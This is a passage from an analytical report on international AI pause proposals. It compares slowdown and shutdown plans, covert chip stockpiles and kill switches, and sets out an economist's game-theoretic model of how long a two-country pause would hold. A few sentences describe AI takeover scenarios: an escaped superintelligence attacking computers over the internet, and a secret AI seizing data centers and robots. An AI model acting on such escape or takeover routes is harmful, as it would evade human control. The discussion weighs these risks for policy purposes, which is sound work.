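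A secret project would probably not work faster under Plan S than under Plan A, and it might be slower because nobody would be publishing new methods for it to copy. But any progress would put it ahead of the rest of the world, so a successful violation would be worth more.

The reader who proposed dismantling the industry was less worried about covert projects, for several reasons. Governments that had just destroyed their own chip factories would be seriously afraid of AI, so perhaps neither the United States nor China would want such a project. The reader also put the chance that espionage would expose one at over 70 percent, and thought other countries would probably then bomb it. If that is the chance over a decade, it equals about 11 percent a year. The 70 percent figure is a guess, but the slow progress in the team's example gives intelligence agencies ten years to find the project.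 They would have much less time if the project already had a good enough method and needed only one large training run. A run at the scale of Grok 4 would take 100,000 H100s about two months.

Hidden chips would also wear out, though the evidence on how quickly is weak. If 62 percent survive each five-year period and methods become 10 to 100 times better, the chips left after ten years would match what 380,000 to 3.8 million chips could do at the start. If only 10 percent survive each period, they would match 10,000 to 100,000, so the project would be no stronger than when it began. The reader's argument works if governments dismantle the factories. It is weaker for the original Plan S, since a project could divert replacements from factories that were still operating.

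Even a successful secret project might struggle to use its AI. The reader expects that a country would need robots, factories, drones and more chips to turn a smarter AI into military power. In a world without much advanced computing, others would notice this construction and attack it. Under Plan A, much of what the project needed would already exist by the late 2030s, including huge data centers and an economy full of robots. A secretly developed AI might need to take over only a few percent of them. On this view, Plan A's slowdown is more vulnerable to cheating than the shutdown.

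This is a good argument about conquest but a weaker one about losing control of AI. An escaped superintelligence might not need its owner to win a war, and it could attack computers over the internet before it had any robots. The reader accepts that the argument fails if a superintelligence could build powerful weapons in a basement, without visible industry.

Others in the discussion doubted that fear would stop governments from cheating. In a simple model with two players, each can gain power by developing AI beyond the level that would be best for both. If both become more afraid, they agree to a lower limit, but each still gains by exceeding it. The reader answered that countries sometimes keep promises even when breaking them would pay. The game-theoretic argument also depends on leaders expecting to control a superintelligence. They may instead think it would kill them too, in which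 case they would gain nothing by building one.

Cheating could also happen inside declared data centers. Under Plan S, nearly any frontier training would be a violation, so the rule would be fairly simple to check. Under Plan A, inspectors would have to distinguish permitted training from research that advanced AI too quickly. One reader imagined an Indian company that publishes a vague paper on a dataset for making AI smoother to use. Academics notice that the model seems smarter, but regulators are busy with other complaints, and rival companies have copied the method by the time governments discuss it. The reader doubts that such rules could slow progress more than twofold and trusts governments more to control physical objects such as GPUs.

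The team has not settled how Plan A and Plan S compare, and it told readers that the answer was not obvious either way. It studies such cases with one model of AI progress and another of covert sites. On the evidence so far, a given stock of hidden chips seems more valuable to a cheat under Plan S, while Plan A offers more opportunities to cheat in the open and more machines to seize afterward.

### Stored computing power

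Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI could improve itself, objects that Plan A adds "dry tinder" because it would let the world build far more data centers while forbidding their owners from using them for the most dangerous research. If the rules broke down, the owners could quickly redirect all that computing power to building a superintelligence, so a government would not need to have hidden any chips in advance.

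The plan is to destroy the new computing power if the deal fails. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each side could control kill switches in the other's new data centers. The two countries could also build the data centers on foreign territory, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that a rival could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a world war. A reader objected that Mongolia's power grid has a capacity of only about 2 gigawatts. The AI Futures Project replied that new power plants would have to be built with the data centers anyway.

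This answer covers only chips made after the deal begins. If the 200 million existing H100-equivalents survived, they could together match Grok 4's training run in about 42 minutes, at MIRI's assumed speed. Plan S has the same weakness, because it leaves existing data centers running. Plan A would make the problem worse if the new chips were not destroyed as planned, for instance because a government had disabled the kill switches or moved chips out before breaking the deal.

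Capping the number of chips instead would reduce the computing power released if the deal broke down. A scenario contributor from the nonprofit Lightcone favors a version of Plan A that does this and lets research on methods continue more slowly, and thinks it could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. One of the authors ranks it among about five plans that compete with Plan A and says it would be easier to enforce. But it gives up one of Plan A's protections against covert projects, because more of the world's progress would come from methods that a hidden project could copy.

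## A model of how long two rivals would keep a pause

The suggestion that a shutdown might last about ten years is based on judgment and a few old arms treaties. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) instead calculates a duration from a mathematical model of two countries that agree to pause. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, gets 18.9 months in the main example. That figure depends on invented payoffs and on computing power growing quickly throughout the pause. A halt like MIRI's would try to prevent that growth.

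### The argument in words

One country, the leader, has better AI than the other, the follower. Both stop improving their AI, so the gap between them stays the same, but both keep adding chips. If the follower starts a secret program in the second year, it has far more computing power than it would have had on the first day, so it needs less time to overtake the leader's frozen AI.

The leader therefore has less and less time to notice the follower's program and restart its own. To keep deterring the follower, inspectors have to find violations faster, which costs more. Eventually the inspections cost one of the countries more than it gains from the agreement, and it refuses to pay.

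### The main equations

Computing power K grows exponentially:

K(t) = K0 × e^(g × t),

where t is in months and g is set so that K doubles every six months. That matches the growth of training compute since the early 2010s, according to Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a companion paper. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year.

The follower improves in two ways:

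speed of follower = a × e^(γ × t) × φ + δ × (F − F_B).

The first term is the follower's own research. It starts at speed a and grows at rate γ as chips accumulate, and φ accounts for research speeding up as AI improves. The second term is diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. F is the leader's capability, F_B is the follower's, and each month diffusion closes a fraction δ of the gap between them.

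Diffusion fades as the follower approaches a halted leader, because there is less left to copy. If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed, it would catch up in

(1 ÷ δ) × ln(1 + δ × G ÷ a) months,

where G is the gap at the start. This is how a follower that is six months behind can need 12 months to catch up. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 post on domestic regulation. To fit them, Gan has to assume that diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured this share directly.

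The rest of the model is a game. Each country gets a payoff C if both comply, B if it cheats and succeeds, and R if both race. If the leader discovers the cheating in time, it restarts development and both get R. With m discoveries per month on average and a response window of w months, a cheat gets caught in time with probability 1 − e^(−m × w). Complying is at least as good as cheating if

m ≥ ξ ÷ w, where ξ = ln[(B − R) ÷ (C − R)].

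So when the window halves, the necessary monitoring doubles. Each country pays η for each unit of monitoring and will accept at most

m ≤ (C − R) ÷ η.

The agreement can hold only while the first limit is below the second.

### The main example

Gan sets the payoffs at 2.5 for cooperation, 3.2 for successful cheating and 1.0 for a race. That makes ξ equal to ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), or 0.383. With a monitoring cost of 27, neither country will pay for more than 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.0556 discoveries a month. The shortest workable window is therefore

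0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Discoveries needed per month | Payoff after monitoring costs (a race pays 1.0) | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 | No |

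The window drops below 6.89 months at month 18.9. At month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections.

At the start of the pause in this model, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would catch only 32 percent of cheats in time, because that risk is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average. The other 68 percent would succeed. Reducing that to 10 percent would require 0.19 discoveries a month, about three and a half times the most the countries would pay for. Deterrence may be enough for two governments competing for advantage, but it is a weak standard for MIRI, which thinks a single successful cheat could kill everyone.

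Under the model, the invented detection rates used earlier for secret data centers would give different results. Five independent methods that together expose 41 percent of projects a year would deter cheating until just before month 12. If a careful project has only a 10 percent chance of exposure a year, the leader would need a window of almost 44 months, so the agreement would never hold.

### How far the date moves

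| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would get 60 percent of control after a race, instead of half | 2.9 |
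| The follower has as much compute as the leader and does not rely on diffusion | Never holds |

Matched safety research makes cooperation less risky and so more valuable. In a simulated 36-month pause, it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 32 percent. Gan applies the same cut to the 10 percent risk assumed in the payoffs, which shortens the necessary window to 5.44 months.

The example assumes a pause of 36 months. A rival that started cheating after month 31.8 could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule, so that figure does not mark when the pause would collapse. In a halt with no end date, the same equations allow cooperation until about month 37.

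The date also depends on how dangerous governments think a race would be. In the main example, a race carries a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan also tries 80 percent, the simulations' estimate for a race that starts on the first day of the pause. At that risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than answer a violation by racing, so its threat to restart doesn't deter the other side. After 6.1 months, safety research has lowered the risk enough for the threat to work, and the agreement can hold from then until month 10.4. With a 28 percent chance of catastrophe, the threat works from the first day, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement lasts 0.1 months, or about three days.

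The results of those simulations depend on what happens after one country becomes the first to build AI better than top human experts. If both countries keep a 24-month pause, the chance of catastrophe is 7 percent if the first country then removes the danger from the other, and 79 percent if the other keeps developing AI.

A follower that overtakes a paused leader may not stay ahead. If the follower cheated from the first day while the leader waited the full 36 months, the follower would move ahead for a time, but the leader would still reach the top-expert level first, in month 39.6. The game therefore describes cases where a follower benefits from cheating because a temporary lead is useful, for example in a military crisis.

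### What if chips are frozen but methods improve?

Gan assumes that a cheating follower can use a research program that has grown with the country's whole stock of chips. Under MIRI's draft, a covert project would have only the chips it had hidden or diverted.

If neither chips nor methods improved, γ would be zero. With the other inputs unchanged, the follower would need about 15 months to catch up whenever it started, so the window would never shrink and the agreement could hold indefinitely. Gan's proof that cooperation must eventually fail requires research capacity to keep growing, so it does not apply here. The closest test in the paper halves the growth of the follower's research capacity, which lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3.

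The paper doesn't cover a freeze on chips during which methods improve. One rough extension is to count better methods as extra chips, as in the earlier calculation for hidden chips that wear out. The next table shows the results of the model's equations for several growth rates, with the follower's starting speed, the payoffs and the monitoring cost unchanged from the main example.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | What could produce it | How long the agreement can hold |
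|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | Frozen chips, methods improving at Epoch AI's best guess | 10 months |
| 4-fold | The model's own assumption | 18.9 months |
| 3-fold | Frozen chips, methods improving at the older estimated rate | 25 months |
| 2.5-fold | Chips growing at their recent rate, no better methods | 31 months |
| 1.5-fold | Frozen chips, methods improving as Rahman assumes for a halt | 6 years |
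| 1.12-fold | Frozen chips, research at a tenth of the pace that gives 3-fold | 24 years |
| None | Frozen chips and frozen methods | No limit |

On this reading, freezing chips alone gains little. If research progress continues at threefold a year, the agreement lasts about six months longer than in the main example, and at tenfold it ends sooner. Combining a chip freeze with a mostly effective research ban could make the agreement last for decades. This supports MIRI's view that a halt has to restrict research as well as hardware. However, the individual dates are not very reliable. The model already counts some improvements in methods as capability, so the table may count them twice, and a method that reduces the compute needed for training may not speed up research by the same amount.

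### Other mismatches with MIRI's halt

The pause in the model begins when the leader's AI can fully automate software engineering. MIRI wants to stop before that. If the pause began earlier, a covert project would have weaker AI to help with its research and would probably work more slowly.

The window in Gan's model also ends at a different point, when the follower overtakes the leader's frozen AI, whereas the window for a halt ends when someone builds catastrophically dangerous AI. If AI becomes that dangerous only far beyond the leader's frozen level, a cheat would still have a long way to go after overtaking. It would also have nothing left to copy, and in the model its own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's pace.

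The model's payoffs are a poor fit for a halt if leaders share MIRI's fears. In the main example, a country that advances alone runs a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. If its leaders put that risk above 34 percent, with everything else unchanged, even successful cheating would be worse for them than cooperation, and the agreement would need no monitoring to deter them. But the same fear would also make the threat to restart a race unconvincing. The model leaves out the other responses to a violation that MIRI's draft relies on, including sanctions and disrupting the project by force.

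### Estimates of how long restraint would last

The game has only two players, so it leaves out the possibility that a third country breaks the pause. Scher and colleagues do consider that possibility. They estimate that a Chinese company would take six months to catch up with a halted United States. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they expect the next closest developer would likely catch up "in a couple of years". They base both figures on an October 2025 comparison of countries' AI models and do not present a calculation. They also say they don't know how long it would take to go from the existing frontier to superintelligence, so neither figure is a forecast of when the danger would arrive.

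The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, close to the six months in MIRI's paper, but expects China to need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It argues that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms Americans discovered, and that this progress would slow if American AI stopped advancing. Gan's model also uses a year, but it takes that figure from the AI Futures Project's post, so it isn't independent evidence for the estimate. The AI Futures Project concludes that pacing within one country can gain "at most a year or so", while international agreements could gain years and potentially decades.

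Dario Amodei has suggested that slowing capability gains could give safety work an extra year or two, as Gan reports in the companion paper. He was not estimating how long an agreement would last.

*AI breakout time*, a September 2026 post on LessWrong, discusses how much warning a pause should provide. It takes the idea of breakout time from the 2015 Iran deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a nuclear bomb. For AI, the post recommends limits that would keep a skilled, well-funded team two to three years away from dangerous capabilities. The extra margin allows for error, because a pause designed to provide three years of warning might provide only one, which is about as long as slow institutions need to react.

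| Source | Duration | Kind of figure | What ends the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, United States alone | About 6 months | Rough forecast | A Chinese company catches up |
| AI Futures Project, United States alone | About 1 year | Rough forecast | China catches up |
| Scher and colleagues, United States and China | A couple of years | Rough forecast | A developer in a third country catches up |
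| AI Futures Project, international agreement | Years, potentially decades | Judgment | The agreement breaks down or has served its purpose |
| AI Futures Project, shutdown (Plan S) | Perhaps a decade | Judgment, partly from secondhand summaries | The agreement breaks down |
| Gan, main example | 18.9 months | Illustration | Monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth |
| *AI breakout time* | 2 to 3 years | Design target | A violator reaches dangerous capabilities |

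The 18.9-month figure is the least suitable as a forecast, although it looks the most precise. Gan calls such dates conditional boundaries rather than estimated treaty lifetimes and says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The model is more useful for showing what would shorten or lengthen an agreement.

*AI breakout time* proposes adjusting the limits during the pause to keep the warning time from shrinking. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the authorities could lower the limit on chip holdings, or destroy the weights of the strongest permitted model and fall back to a weaker one. The author's gut instinct is that a pause starting in 2026 should already destroy the weights of GPT-6 and Anthropic's strongest models. But a violator could still start from the best models with public weights, which the post estimates are six to eight months behind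 the leaders.
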